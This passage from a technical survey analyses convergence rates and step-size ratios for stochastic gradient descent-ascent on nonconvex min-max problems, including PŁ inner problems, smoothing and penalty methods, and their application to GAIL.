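The convergence theorem for GAIL requires the reward step size to be larger than the policy step size by a factor proportional to 1/μ. Guarantees for general problems require a larger ratio, with an inner step size of order κ² times the outer one. Ha (2026) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* that no ratio of smaller order works for every problem whose inner side satisfies only the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, which is weaker than strong concavity. Alternating updates make descent-ascent faster on convex-concave problems, but Ha's worst-case rate is the same for alternating and simultaneous updates.

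### Tracking a moving maximiser

Suppose f is smooth with constant L and strongly concave in y with constant μ. Two effects determine how far y lags behind the best response y\*(x). An ascent step of size 1/L shrinks the distance to the current maximiser by a factor of at most 1 − 1/κ. The outer step then moves x, and the maximiser moves up to κ times as far as x does. Writing d_t for the distance from y_t to y\*(x_t), this gives

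$$d_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)d_t+\kappa\,\eta_x\|\nabla_xf(x_t,y_t)\|.$$

If the size of the outer gradient stays roughly constant, the lag settles where the two effects balance, at d = κ²η_x‖∇_x f‖. The error this causes in the gradient of Φ is at most L times the lag, or κ²Lη_x‖∇_x f‖. This bound is a small fraction of the gradient only if η_x is a small fraction of 1/(κ²L). Since the inner step is 1/L, the step-size ratio ρ has to be of order κ².

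Lin and colleagues set η_x = 1/(16(κ+1)²L) and η_y = 1/L, so for κ = 10 the inner step is 1,936 times the outer one. Their proof tracks the squared lag δ_t = d_t², which satisfies

$$\delta_t\le\Big(1-\frac1{2\kappa}+4\kappa^3L^2\eta_x^2\Big)\delta_{t-1}+4\kappa^3\eta_x^2\|\nabla\Phi(x_{t-1})\|^2 .$$

With this step size, the term 4κ³L²η_x² is at most 1/(64κ), which is too small to stop the lag from shrinking. Summed over the run, the lag cancels only about 4% of the decrease in Φ, apart from a one-off term for the initial lag.

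Each iteration therefore lowers Φ by an amount of order η_x‖∇Φ‖². If Φ starts Δ above its minimum, the number of iterations needed is of order Δ/(η_xε²), or κ²LΔ/ε². Lag accounts for one of the two factors of κ. With exact gradients of Φ, an algorithm could take steps of order 1/(κL), because Φ is 2κL-smooth, and would need only on the order of κLΔ/ε² iterations.

### Noise under strong concavity

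Noise in the sampled gradients keeps y from settling at its target. With a batch of M samples, each ascent step of size 1/L adds an error with variance up to σ²/(L²M). Earlier errors shrink only by a factor of 1 − 1/κ per iteration, so the errors from roughly κ iterations accumulate. The squared distance from y to its target levels off at around κσ²/(L²M), and the squared error in the outer gradient at around κσ²/M. Reducing this squared gradient error to ε² requires a batch size of order κσ²/ε².

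Lin and colleagues use M = 48κσ²/ε² samples per iteration, which is 48,000 when κ = 10, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The number of iterations is of order κ²ε⁻², so the total number of samples is of order κ³ε⁻⁴. Their technique also works with one sample per iteration, but the total then rises to order κ³ε⁻⁵.

### Inner problems that satisfy only the PŁ condition

The PŁ condition asks that, for every x and y,

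$$\|\nabla_yf(x,y)\|^2\ge2\mu\,\big[\Phi(x)-f(x,y)\big].$$

The slope in y must be steep wherever the value is far below its maximum, so gradient ascent cannot stall there. Strongly concave functions satisfy this condition, but so do many others. For example, −log(1 + y²) satisfies it on the interval from −3 to 3, although it is convex for |y| > 1. So does −(y₁ + y₂)², which has a line of maximisers. Yang, Orvieto and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity*, note that earlier work established the condition for some overparameterised neural networks. The condition may therefore help extend the analysis to inner players whose objectives are not concave, such as some reward networks.

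Yang and colleagues analyse alternating SGDA under this condition, using one sample for each player per iteration. Their inner step size is 68κ² times the outer one. They prove a complexity of κ²ε⁻² with exact gradients and κ⁴ε⁻⁴ with stochastic gradients, for both value and game stationarity.

Since the maximiser need not be unique, their proof does not follow the distance to it. It uses the potential

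$$V_t=\Phi(x_t)+c\,\big[\Phi(x_t)-f(x_t,y_t)\big]$$

with a constant c. Unbiased noise has no first-order effect on the expected value of V, so it enters only through curvature, in proportion to the squares of the step sizes. With a ratio of order κ², the noise in one iteration adds about Lη_y²σ², which is of order κ⁴Lη_x²σ², while progress is of order η_x‖∇Φ‖². Averaging over N iterations gives, up to constants and for small enough steps,

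$$\frac1N\sum_t\mathbb E\|\nabla\Phi(x_t)\|^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{\Delta}{\eta_xN}+\kappa^4L\,\eta_x\sigma^2 .$$

The best η_x makes the two terms equal. The right side is then of order √(κ⁴LΔσ²/N), which reaches ε² when N is of order κ⁴LΔσ²/ε⁴. Shorter steps can therefore replace larger batches here, but the GAIL proof does not allow this.

### Why one bound has κ³ and the other κ⁴

The exponents differ because the inner problems satisfy different conditions. Under strong concavity, the noise of one ascent step adds directly to the squared distance from the maximiser, and about κ of these contributions accumulate. Under the PŁ condition, a proof has to track the value gap Φ(x) − f(x, y) instead. With steps of 1/L and batches of M, noise adds at most σ²/(2LM) to the gap per iteration, so the gap settles at around κσ²/(2LM). The squared distance to the nearest maximiser can be as large as 2/μ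 times the gap, or κ²σ²/(L²M), which is one factor of κ more than under strong concavity.

Large batches do not recover the lost factor in this argument, because the batch size would have to be of order κ²σ²/ε². Over κ²ε⁻² iterations, the total number of samples would again be of order κ⁴ε⁻⁴.

Both results apply to strongly concave problems. With single samples, κ⁴ε⁻⁴ is smaller than κ³ε⁻⁵ when κ is below 1/ε. Yang and colleagues also cite an analysis of a related algorithm, ALSET, that reaches κ³ε⁻⁴ without large batches but assumes strong concavity and Lipschitz second derivatives.

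### A ratio that is too small can produce a cycle

Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, constructed a function on the square [−1, 1]² that satisfies a PŁ condition for both players and has a single stationary point, a saddle point at the origin. When both players move continuously at equal speed, every trajectory from some open set of starting points circles the saddle forever. Close to the origin, the function is γx²/2 + xy − γy²/2 with γ ≈ 0.25, and trajectories there converge. Further out, Mourrat chose the function so that the motion conserves a fourth-power norm, which makes the trajectories closed loops. A modified version is even strongly convex in x.

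*Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2020) proves that, under the same two-sided condition, alternating updates with suitable constant step sizes converge to a saddle point at a geometric rate, with a factor of about 1 − κ⁻³ per iteration. Mourrat notes that positive results of this kind rely on one player moving much faster than the other.

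Mourrat proved the theorem for continuous motion and left finite steps to later work. Ha constructed a cycle that persists with finite steps, in a problem where only the inner player satisfies the PŁ condition. The construction starts from √2 u·a, where u is a two-dimensional outer variable and a is an inner one. With infinitely short steps of equal size, u and a circle forever, but the inner maximum is infinite. Subtracting ‖a‖² makes the maximum finite and gives the value function ½‖u‖², which has its minimum at zero. It also damps the rotation, so u would spiral into the minimum.

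Ha restores the rotation with two more inner coordinates, b, and the objective

$$g(u,a,b)=\sqrt2\,u^{\top}a-\|a\|^2-\tfrac12\|R(a,b)\|^2 .$$

For every a there is some b that makes R zero, so the last term does not change the value function. But b takes time to reach that value. Along the circle ‖u‖ = 1, R stays away from zero and pushes a just enough to cancel the damping. As a result, a keeps circling at distance 1 from the minimum of the bowl, and nearby trajectories drift towards the same circle.

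The cycle arises at a ratio of 1. To get a cycle at a larger ratio ρ, Ha stretches the inner variable relative to the outer one by a factor of √ρ. This flattens the inner problem and lowers its PŁ constant to about L/√ρ. A problem with condition number κ may have a PŁ constant as low as L/κ, so the construction works as long as √ρ is at most a constant times κ. So for every ratio up to a small constant times κ², there is a problem on which no iterate comes near a stationary point, even with exact gradients, and the squared gradient norm of Φ never falls below a fixed fraction of LΔ.

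### A ratio that is too large preserves noise

Raising the ratio above order κ² brings no gain either. If x moves slowly, it takes a long time to descend even a gentle uniform slope, and Ha includes such a slope in the hard problem. The rest of the problem shows how a brief disturbance of y can displace x for much longer than the disturbance lasts. Its core is an objective with outer variable z, inner variables a and b, and a shift δ:

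$$g_\delta(z;a,b)=Lza-\frac{L}{2\kappa}\Big[a^2+(a+b+\delta)^2\Big].$$

The best response is a = κz and b = −κz − δ, and the value function is Lκz²/2 for any δ. Suppose z starts at its optimum, zero, with a = b = 0, and noise then creates the shift δ. The best response is now a = 0 and b = −δ, but gradient ascent moves both variables at first. If z is held at zero, a falls to about −0.27δ and then recovers, while the inner step sizes sum to order κ/L. If z is also updated, the outer gradient is wrong during this dip, and z drifts by about κδ/ρ.

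Because z moves slowly, removing this error takes inner steps whose sizes sum to about ρ/(Lκ), which is ρ/κ² times as long as the error took to form. If ρ = 100κ², for example, the error takes about a hundred times as long to remove as it took to form, and new errors keep forming in the meantime.

Ha creates the shift with another inner coordinate, s, which starts at zero. One noisy gradient moves s by ησ in either direction, where η is the inner step size, and δ then jumps to about √κ·ησ. The slope in s is zero at the new position, so s stays there. A small displacement in s, where the objective is steep, thus becomes a displacement √κ times larger in directions where the objective is nearly flat. This accounts for the extra factor of κ in the squared error. Because δ depends on s through a sine squared, the objective is not concave in s, so the example does not contradict the κ³ bound for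 strongly concave problems.

Let S be the sum of the inner step sizes over the run, leaving aside any initial steps too long to be stable. Ha gives every update its own copy of these coordinates, so that each leaves its own error, and obtains an average squared gradient of at least a constant times

$$\max\Big\{\frac{\rho\Delta}{S},\;\frac{\kappa^4L\sigma^2S}{\rho N}\Big\}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^4L\Delta\sigma^2}{N}} ,$$

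up to a cap of order LΔ. Longer steps speed up the descent along the slope but increase the noise, and the geometric mean of the two terms depends on neither S nor ρ.

Together with the cycle, this gives a lower bound of order κ²LΔ/ε² + κ⁴LΔσ²/ε⁴ on the number of iterations. The bound holds for every fixed ratio and every schedule of non-increasing steps chosen in advance, even if the user knows L, κ, Δ, σ and the length of the run. It matches Yang and colleagues' result for alternating updates, and Ha proves a matching upper bound for simultaneous updates with a ratio of 16κ². The lower bound does not rule out faster convergence with step sizes that rise as well as fall, or with negative steps.

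These are worst cases, and far smaller ratios can work on ordinary problems. Yang and colleagues trained a tiny generative adversarial network with a linear generator and a penalty that gives the inner problem μ = 0.002. L is at least 1, so κ is at least 500, and their theorem would require a ratio of at least 17 million. When they tuned alternating SGDA over a grid of step sizes, the best ratio was 2.

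### Smoothing the outer variable

Ha's lower bound applies to plain SGDA, and a small change to the algorithm escapes it. Smoothed-AGDA keeps a third variable z, a slowly moving average of x, and pulls x towards it:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta_x\big[\hat g_x(x_t,y_t)+p\,(x_t-z_t)\big],\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta_y\,\hat g_y(x_{t+1},y_t),$$

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+\beta\,(x_{t+1}-z_t).$$

The pull corresponds to adding (p/2)‖x − z‖² to the objective. The curvature of f in x can be as negative as −L, so with p = 2L the new objective is strongly convex in x for fixed z. Both players can then move quickly towards the solution of this easier problem, while z follows slowly, with β of order 1/κ. Yang and colleagues make the outer player's step 48 times longer than the inner player's.

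Each update of z is an approximate descent step on the Moreau envelope of Φ, which is much smoother than Φ when κ is large. This reduces the number of gradient evaluations to the order of κε⁻² with exact gradients and κ²ε⁻⁴ with stochastic gradients. For κ = 100, the leading noise term is 1/10,000 of plain SGDA's, ignoring constants.

This guarantee is for game stationarity, with the inner gradient at most ε/√κ. Converting the output to value stationarity takes up to κ⁵σ²ε⁻² further samples, apart from logarithmic factors. These extra samples are negligible only once ε² is below about LΔ/κ³, so at moderate tolerances and large κ, Smoothed-AGDA's advantage over plain alternating updates can shrink or disappear. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it still converged clearly faster on small adversarial networks and on a robust regression problem.

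The table gives the total number of gradient samples required, omitting L, Δ, σ and logarithmic factors. The Smoothed-AGDA row applies only when ε is small enough.

| Method | Inner problem | Batch size | Exact gradients | Sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous SGDA | strongly concave | κε⁻² | κ²ε⁻² | κ³ε⁻⁴ |
| Simultaneous SGDA | strongly concave | 1 | κ²ε⁻² | κ³ε⁻⁵ |
| SGDA, either order | PŁ | 1 | κ²ε⁻² | κ⁴ε⁻⁴ |
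| Smoothed-AGDA | PŁ | 1 | κε⁻² | κ²ε⁻⁴ |

All these rates concern expected values, which are averages over many runs. A user who trains once may want a bound that holds for that run with probability 1 − p. Markov's inequality gives such a bound if the expected squared gradient is at most pε² instead of ε², but this multiplies κ⁴ε⁻⁴ by 1/p², or 10,000 for p = 1%. High-probability analyses are meant to give a much milder dependence on p. Ha proved such guarantees for SGDA in a separate paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, and Laguel and colleagues did so for Smoothed-AGDA in 2024.

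### Why a smaller ratio is enough for GAIL

The tracking argument would also require a ratio of order 1/μ² in GAIL. Each reward step closes a fraction η_θμ of the gap to the best response, and the best response moves up to S_ω/μ times as far as the policy parameters. Balancing these two effects gives a ratio of S_ω²/μ². Chen and colleagues' proof improves on this ratio because the players' cross terms cancel in its potential function, whereas the tracking argument treats every movement of the best response as harmful.

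Their ratio of order 1/μ is consistent with Ha's lower bound because the inner problems differ. In GAIL, the reward player's objective is a quadratic with curvature exactly μ in every direction, whereas Ha's cycling objective cannot be strongly concave in its inner variables. Ha's objective is linear in the outer variable, so strong concavity would make it convex-concave. The distance to the saddle point would then shrink whenever the inner variable was away from its saddle value, and no trajectory could return to its starting point.

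A simple example shows that the dependence on 1/μ is necessary. Let

$$f(\omega,\theta)=\omega\theta-\tfrac12\omega^2-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\theta^2,\qquad 0<\mu<1.$$

The best response is θ = ω/μ, and Φ(ω) = ½(1/μ − 1)ω² has its minimum at zero. But while θ lags behind its best response, the term −½ω² pushes ω away from zero. For short steps, the linear dynamics converge only if ρ > 1/μ. With μ = 0.3 this threshold is 3.3, while the GAIL theorem, with L_ω = S_ω = 1 as here, requires 117. The theorem's bound has the right order in μ, but its constant is 35 times larger than this example needs.

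Lin and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2022), who reached the same conclusion for general strongly concave inner problems. Their local analysis shows that a ratio of order κ is necessary and sufficient near a stationary point. The guarantee from Lin and colleagues, which holds from any starting point, still uses a ratio of order κ².

### What alternation gains

In the earlier example f(x, y) = xy, simultaneous updates with step size η for both players multiply the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²) each time. Alternating updates stay bounded because, if y moves first, they conserve the quantity

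$$x^2+y^2+\eta\,xy .$$

This follows by substitution. If the new y is w = y + ηx, then the new x is x − ηw. Substituting these into the formula gives x² − ηxw + w², and replacing w with y + ηx recovers the original expression. The iterates therefore stay on an ellipse for η below 2. Starting from (1, 1) with η = 0.1, their distance from the solution remains between 1.41 and 1.49.

Alternating iterates do not converge on this problem either, but their averages do. Each update adds ηx_t to y, so after T iterations

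$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}x_t=\frac{y_T-y_0}{\eta T}.$$

Since y stays bounded, the average is at most about 25/T in this example. The same identity holds for simultaneous updates, but y_T grows without bound in that case.

Constraints complicate this argument, because projection at the boundary destroys the conserved quantity. Nan and colleagues studied matrix games, in which each player chooses a probability distribution over finitely many actions and the payoff is yᵀAx. They assume an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability. If η is at most the smallest of those probabilities divided by the norm of A, the average iterates satisfy

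$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar x,\bar y)\le\frac{9+4\eta\|A\|}{\eta T}.$$

For rock-paper-scissors, where each action has probability ⅓ and ‖A‖ = √3, the largest permitted step is 0.19 and the bound is about 54/T. The proof uses an energy that resembles the conserved quantity above, with the sign of the product term reversed because x moves first. The energy falls when the iterates hit the boundary. Once they stop hitting it, the energy stays constant and the iterates cycle in the interior.

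With simultaneous updates, the error bound for the averaged iterates falls only like 1/√T after T iterations. For games without an interior equilibrium, Nan and colleagues prove a 1/T rate for alternating updates only when the iterates start close enough to an equilibrium. Their numerical worst-case calculations for up to 50 iterations suggest that this rate may hold more generally. In their experiments on random games, alternating updates followed the 1/T rate over a million iterations, while simultaneous updates with the same constant step size failed to converge.

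Alternation also helps when both versions converge. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, consider objectives that are strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. They use separate condition numbers κ_x and κ_y for the two players, and κ_xy = L_xy/√(μ_xμ_y) for the coupling between them, where L_xy limits how fast one player's gradient changes with the other's position. Up to constants and a factor of log(1/ε), the iteration counts are

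$$\text{simultaneous: }\kappa_x+\kappa_y+\kappa_{xy}^2,\qquad \text{alternating: }\kappa_x+\kappa_y+\kappa_{xy}\big(\sqrt{\kappa_x}+\sqrt{\kappa_y}\big).$$

If all three condition numbers are 100, the formulas give 10,200 for simultaneous updates and 2,200 for alternating updates. The count for simultaneous updates is also a lower bound for any constant step sizes, so the advantage of alternating updates on strongly coupled problems is real and not just the result of a better proof.

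Negative momentum further increases the advantage of alternating over simultaneous updates. In *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026) add −½ times the previous movement to each alternating step, which damps the rotation. With steps of 1/(5L), the method converges on every smooth convex-concave problem that has a saddle point, and the average squared gradient norm falls like 1/T. If the problem is strongly convex and strongly concave, the method needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) iterations. Simultaneous updates with negative momentum need at least κ^1.5 log(1/ε) iterations in that setting, and on the objective xy they diverge for every step size and momentum.

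No comparable advantage appears in the nonconvex-PŁ setting, where Ha's lower bound and the matching upper bounds have the same order for alternating and simultaneous updates. The large step-size ratio helps to explain this. Which player moves first affects only the initial half-step, so we can treat alternating updates as moving x first. They then differ from simultaneous updates only in that the inner gradient uses the new x. With Lin and colleagues' step sizes, x moves so little that this changes the inner gradient by at most 1/(16κ²) of the outer gradient's size.

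GAIL users work with much smaller ratios. Chen and colleagues used a reward step only 2 to 3.3 times their policy step, so the policy moves much further in each iteration and the order of updates could matter more. The convex-concave results suggest that alternation would help at such ratios, but none of the nonconvex theorems above quantifies the benefit.

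## When the inner problem is concave but not strongly concave

The rates in the previous section grow with κ = L/μ, so they become useless as μ approaches zero. Plain descent-ascent still converges without strong concavity, but it needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ exact gradients or ε⁻⁸ sampled ones. A small penalty on y, a slowly moving centre for x, or both can reduce the number of exact gradients to between ε⁻³ and ε⁻⁴, depending on the measure of stationarity.

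### A maximiser that jumps

Without the quadratic penalty in GAIL, a tiny change in the policy can move the best reward parameters θ\* across the whole ball. In the lane example, where the expert is outside its lane 5% of the time, θ\* is B if the learner is outside 5.1% of the time and −B if it is outside 4.9%. The value function has its kink at 5%, where θ\* jumps.

The tracking argument fails for two reasons. First, each ascent step no longer shrinks the distance to the maximiser, because the contraction factor 1 − 1/κ becomes 1. Second, the maximiser can move any distance within 𝒴, no matter how short the outer step is.

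The maximum value moves much less. If the outer gradient never exceeds G in norm, Φ changes by at most G times the distance x moves. Lin and colleagues therefore track the shortfall in value,

$$e_t=\Phi(x_t)-f(x_t,y_t),$$

and treat the inner player as solving a concave problem that changes slowly. Their proof cuts the run into windows of W iterations. Within a window it compares every y_t with one fixed point y°, a maximiser for the x at the start of the window. If x moves first and the ascent step has size 1/L, concavity and smoothness give

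$$f(x_t,y^\circ)-f(x_t,y_t)\le\frac L2\Big(\|y_{t-1}-y^\circ\|^2-\|y_t-y^\circ\|^2\Big).$$

Summed over a window, the distances cancel except for the first and last, which leaves at most LD²/2, where D is the diameter of 𝒴. The point y° gradually goes out of date as x moves, which costs at most 2η_xG² for each iteration since the window began. Apart from a start-up term, the average shortfall is therefore at most

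$$\eta_xG^2W+\frac{LD^2}{2W}.$$

The algorithm does not use W, so the proof can choose the value that minimizes the bound, which is then GD√(2Lη_x). A smaller outer step size η_x therefore reduces the bound on the shortfall, but only in proportion to √η_x.

The other half of the proof treats the outer updates as inexact descent on the Moreau envelope of Φ. If the envelope starts Δ above its minimum, then after T iterations

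$$\frac1T\sum_t\|\nabla\widetilde\Phi(x_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{4\Delta}{\eta_xT}+\frac{8L}{T}\sum_te_t+4LG^2\eta_x .$$

The middle term is of order √η_x, so bringing it down to ε² requires η_x of order ε⁴. The first term then requires T of order Δ/(η_xε²), or L³G²D²Δ/ε⁶. With all constants equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, Lin and colleagues' outer step is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, about 41 million times smaller than the inner step.

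With sampled gradients, each ascent step adds up to η_yσ² to the shortfall, so the inner step must shrink to order ε². The outer step must be smaller than the inner step by a factor of order ε⁴, so it is of order ε⁶, and the number of iterations rises to order ε⁻⁸. One sample per iteration is enough, but halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 256.

These guarantees apply only to x. The inner variable may keep moving a long way even when x is almost stationary, so the guarantees do not contradict the cycling of descent-ascent on f = xy.

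*Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems* (Boţ and Böhm, 2020) proves the same rates for alternating updates. The objective may have kinks in x if it is weakly convex in x, and it may include nonsmooth regularisers for either player. The method handles the regularisers with proximal steps, which generalise projection. Each proximal step chooses the point that minimises the regulariser plus a penalty on the distance from where the gradient step ended. Alternation hardly affects the analysis. The bound on the average shortfall contains W, where the bound of Lin and colleagues for simultaneous updates contains W + 1.

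### Adding a small penalty

The standard remedy is to restore strong concavity by running the algorithm on

$$f(x,y)-\frac{\mu}{2}\|y\|^2 .$$

The penalty changes the inner gradient by μ‖y‖, which is at most μD if 𝒴 contains the origin. A pair that is game stationary to within ε/2 for the penalised problem is therefore game stationary to within ε for the original one if μ = ε/(2D). A larger μ would make the problem easier but the answer too inaccurate. With this choice κ is about 2LD/ε, and the rates for plain updates become

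$$\kappa^2\varepsilon^{-2}\;\to\;\varepsilon^{-4},\qquad \kappa^4\varepsilon^{-4}\;\to\;\varepsilon^{-8}.$$

This is a large improvement on ε⁻⁶ with exact gradients, but no improvement with single samples, where Lin and colleagues reach ε⁻⁸ without a penalty and for value stationarity, the more demanding measure. The second substitution is also only an estimate, since Yang and colleagues derived κ⁴ε⁻⁴ for an inner variable without constraints. Large batches help somewhat, because Lin and colleagues' κ³ε⁻⁴ becomes ε⁻⁷ with batches of order ε⁻³.

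A fixed penalty requires choosing the tolerance in advance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Single-loop Alternating Gradient Projection Algorithm*, avoid this by shrinking the penalty during the run. At iteration k, their method takes a projected descent step on x and then a projected ascent step on y with penalty μ_k:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal X}\big(x_k-\eta_{x,k}\nabla_xf(x_k,y_k)\big),$$

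$$y_{k+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal Y}\big(y_k+\eta_y[\nabla_yf(x_{k+1},y_k)-\mu_ky_k]\big).$$

The inner step stays constant, the penalty falls like k^(−1/4), and the outer step falls like k^(−1/2). The condition number at iteration k is then of order k^(1/4), and the ratio of the inner step to the outer step grows like its square, which is consistent with the tracking argument. The penalty's effect on the inner gradient falls to order ε after about ε⁻⁴ iterations. Xu and colleagues prove that the method finds a game-stationary pair in order ε⁻⁴ iterations when both 𝒳 and 𝒴 are bounded.

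The constants are again large. Suppose L = 1, every point of 𝒴 is within distance 1 of the origin, and the inner step is 0.1, the largest the theorem allows. The penalty is then 9.5·k^(−1/4), and it takes 1.3 billion iterations to fall to 0.05, the level the proof uses for a tolerance of 0.1.

### Why value stationarity needs a smaller penalty

A penalty of order ε is too large if the goal is a small gradient of Φ. In the earlier example f(x, y) = ½x²y, with x and y in [−1, 1], Φ(x) = ½x². With a penalty, the best response to a small x is y = x²/(2μ), and the penalised value function is x⁴/(8μ), which is much flatter than Φ near zero. Its slope is at most ε for all x up to (2με)^(1/3). If ε and μ are both 0.01, the largest such x is 0.058, where the slope of Φ is also 0.058, almost six times ε. Reducing μ to ε² = 0.0001 lowers both this x and the slope of Φ there to 0.013.

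Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing Meets Perturbation*, prove a general inequality that explains this. If r_x and r_y are the sizes of the two players' gradients, corrected for constraints, then

$$\|\nabla\widetilde\Phi(x)\|^2\le8LD\,r_y+4r_x^2 .$$

The outer residual r_x only has to be of order ε, but the inner residual r_y has to be of order ε². The penalty can increase the inner residual by as much as μD, so μ has to be of order ε²/(LD²), which makes κ of order ε⁻². With exact gradients, the rate κ²ε⁻² becomes ε⁻⁶, the same as without a penalty. With sampled gradients, even the large-batch rate κ³ε⁻⁴ becomes ε⁻¹⁰, which is worse than the ε⁻⁸ rate of plain updates.

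### What the penalty changes in GAIL

Chen and colleagues call their penalised objective a slightly modified version of the GAIL problem and μ a tuning parameter. At an exact stationary pair of the modified problem, the inner gradient of the original objective can be as large as μB. With their values of μ = 0.3 and B = 1, this bound is 0.3.

How much this affects the policy depends on the entropy weight λ. Let J be the Jacobian of the feature mismatch m with respect to the policy parameters. If λ = 0 and m ≠ 0, the gradient of the value function is Jᵀm/μ where the penalty keeps θ\* inside the ball, and B·Jᵀm/‖m‖ where it does not or where there is no penalty. Both gradients are zero exactly when Jᵀm = 0. Policies with m = 0 are also stationary with or without the penalty, so when λ = 0 the penalty does not change which policies are exactly stationary.

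With an entropy bonus, the penalty does change the solution. Suppose the expert in the one-state task chooses the first action 90% of the time, with B = 1 and λ = 0.1. Without a penalty, the learner also settles at 90%, because the kink in the value function is steep enough to outweigh the entropy bonus. A penalty with μ = 0.3 removes the kink, and the learner settles at 84.8%. With μ = 0.03, it settles at 89.4%.

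Under Chen and colleagues' theorem, a smaller μ requires smaller policy steps, which slows the algorithm. With L_ω = S_ω = 1, lowering μ from 0.3 to 0.03 raises the smallest permitted step-size ratio from 117 to 1,167 and lowers the largest permitted policy step from 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁶. Recovering the original objective exactly would require letting μ go to zero, where the theorem permits no positive policy step.

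### Pulling the outer variable towards a moving centre

Smoothing instead changes the outer player's problem by pulling x towards a slowly moving centre z, as Smoothed-AGDA does under the PŁ condition. The idea comes from *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems* (2020), which proves a rate of ε⁻⁴ for general nonconvex-concave problems. The rate improves to ε⁻² when Φ is the maximum of finitely many smooth functions. Boţ and Böhm mention a problem of this form, in which an image classifier is trained to minimise its loss on the image class where that loss is highest.

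Both players take steps of order 1/L, while z covers only a fraction β of its distance to x at each iteration. In Li and colleagues' analysis, a potential function falls at every iteration by at least a constant times Lβ‖x − z‖². The pull L‖x − z‖ must shrink to order ε before x is nearly stationary for the original problem. If the potential starts Δ above its minimum, this takes on the order of

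$$\frac{L\Delta}{\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

iterations, so the speed depends on how large β can be.

Without a penalty on y, the proof requires β to be of order ε²/(LD)², which gives a rate of ε⁻⁴. With a penalty, β can be of order μ/L. For game stationarity, μ can be of order ε, which improves the rate to ε⁻³. For value stationarity, μ must be of order ε², so β is no larger than before and the rate remains ε⁻⁴.

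The table shows Li and colleagues' comparison of single-loop methods with exact gradients.

| Method | Game stationarity | Value stationarity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain updates | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁶ |
| Penalty on y | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁶ |
| Smoothing of x | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁴ |
| Penalty and smoothing | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁴ |

With ε = 0.01 and all constants equal to 1, these rates range from a million to a trillion iterations. Before this comparison, the penalty and smoothing seemed equally good because authors quoted ε⁻⁴ for both without distinguishing the two measures. For each method in the table, Li and colleagues construct problems on which it needs as many iterations as its rate allows, which shows that the rates are tight. These lower bounds apply to the listed methods with the prescribed step sizes, not to every single-loop method.

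GAIL has to use sampled gradients, which the table does not cover. Smoothed-AGDA's stochastic rate is κ²ε⁻⁴, and substituting κ of order 1/ε suggests ε⁻⁶ for game stationarity with both a penalty and smoothing, compared with ε⁻⁸ for a penalty alone. This is also an extrapolation, because Yang and colleagues proved the κ²ε⁻⁴ rate for unconstrained y, whereas GAIL constrains its reward parameters to a ball.

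## Stage-wise methods that solve the inner maximisation first

A stage-wise method turns the minimax problem into the ordinary problem of minimising Φ. Before each outer step, it runs an inner loop to bring y close to its maximiser, then uses the gradient in x at that point as if it were the gradient of Φ. The proofs are simpler than those for single-loop methods because y stays close to its maximiser. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe such methods as rare in practice, since the inner loop takes so much computation. In GAIL with a linear reward, the inner problem is easy to optimise, and sampling uses the most resources.

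### Danskin's theorem

One stage holds x fixed, moves y towards the maximiser of f(x, ·), computes ∇_x f at the resulting pair and takes one descent step on x. Danskin's theorem explains why this gradient is the right one. If 𝒴 is closed and bounded and f and ∇_x f are continuous, the slope of Φ at x in a direction v is

$$\Phi'(x;v)=\max_{y\in\mathcal Y^*(x)}\langle\nabla_xf(x,y),\,v\rangle,$$

where 𝒴\*(x) is the set of maximisers. If there is only one maximiser y\*(x), this slope is linear in v, which gives the earlier formula ∇Φ(x) = ∇_x f(x, y\*(x)).

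In the earlier example f(x, y) = y(x² − 1) − ½y², the maximiser at x = ½ is y = −0.75. The gradient in x there is 2xy = −0.75, which is the slope of Φ. If the inner loop stops early, at y = −0.70, the computed gradient is −0.70. An outer step of size 0.1 then moves x to 0.57 and lowers Φ from 0.281 to 0.228. The new maximiser is −0.675, so the next stage starts with y within 0.025 of it.

When the inner problem has several maximisers, the gradient at one of them may not give a descent direction for Φ. For f = xy − x² with y in [−1, 1], every y is a maximiser at x = 0, and the gradient in x there is y. If the inner loop stops at y = 0.7, the descent step moves x left, but Φ has a kink at x = 0 and rises in both directions from it. Each such gradient is still a subgradient of Φ, which is enough for a guarantee of slower convergence. Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) report in *Solving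 a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* that Jin and colleagues proved that descent with an exact maximiser at every step takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ outer steps.

Nouiehed and colleagues also show that the gradient formula still holds under the PŁ condition when the maximiser is not unique. For example, the function x² − (y₁ + y₂ − x)² has a line of maximisers, y₁ + y₂ = x, but its gradient in x is 2x at all of them.

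### How precise the inner solution must be

Recall that stopping at distance δ from the maximiser changes the outer gradient by at most Lδ. To see how much error an outer step can tolerate, let g be the computed gradient and suppose f is strongly concave in y, so that Φ is 2κL-smooth. For an outer step size η of at most 1/(2κL),

$$\Phi(x-\eta g)\le\Phi(x)-\frac\eta2\|\nabla\Phi(x)\|^2+\frac\eta2\|g-\nabla\Phi(x)\|^2 .$$

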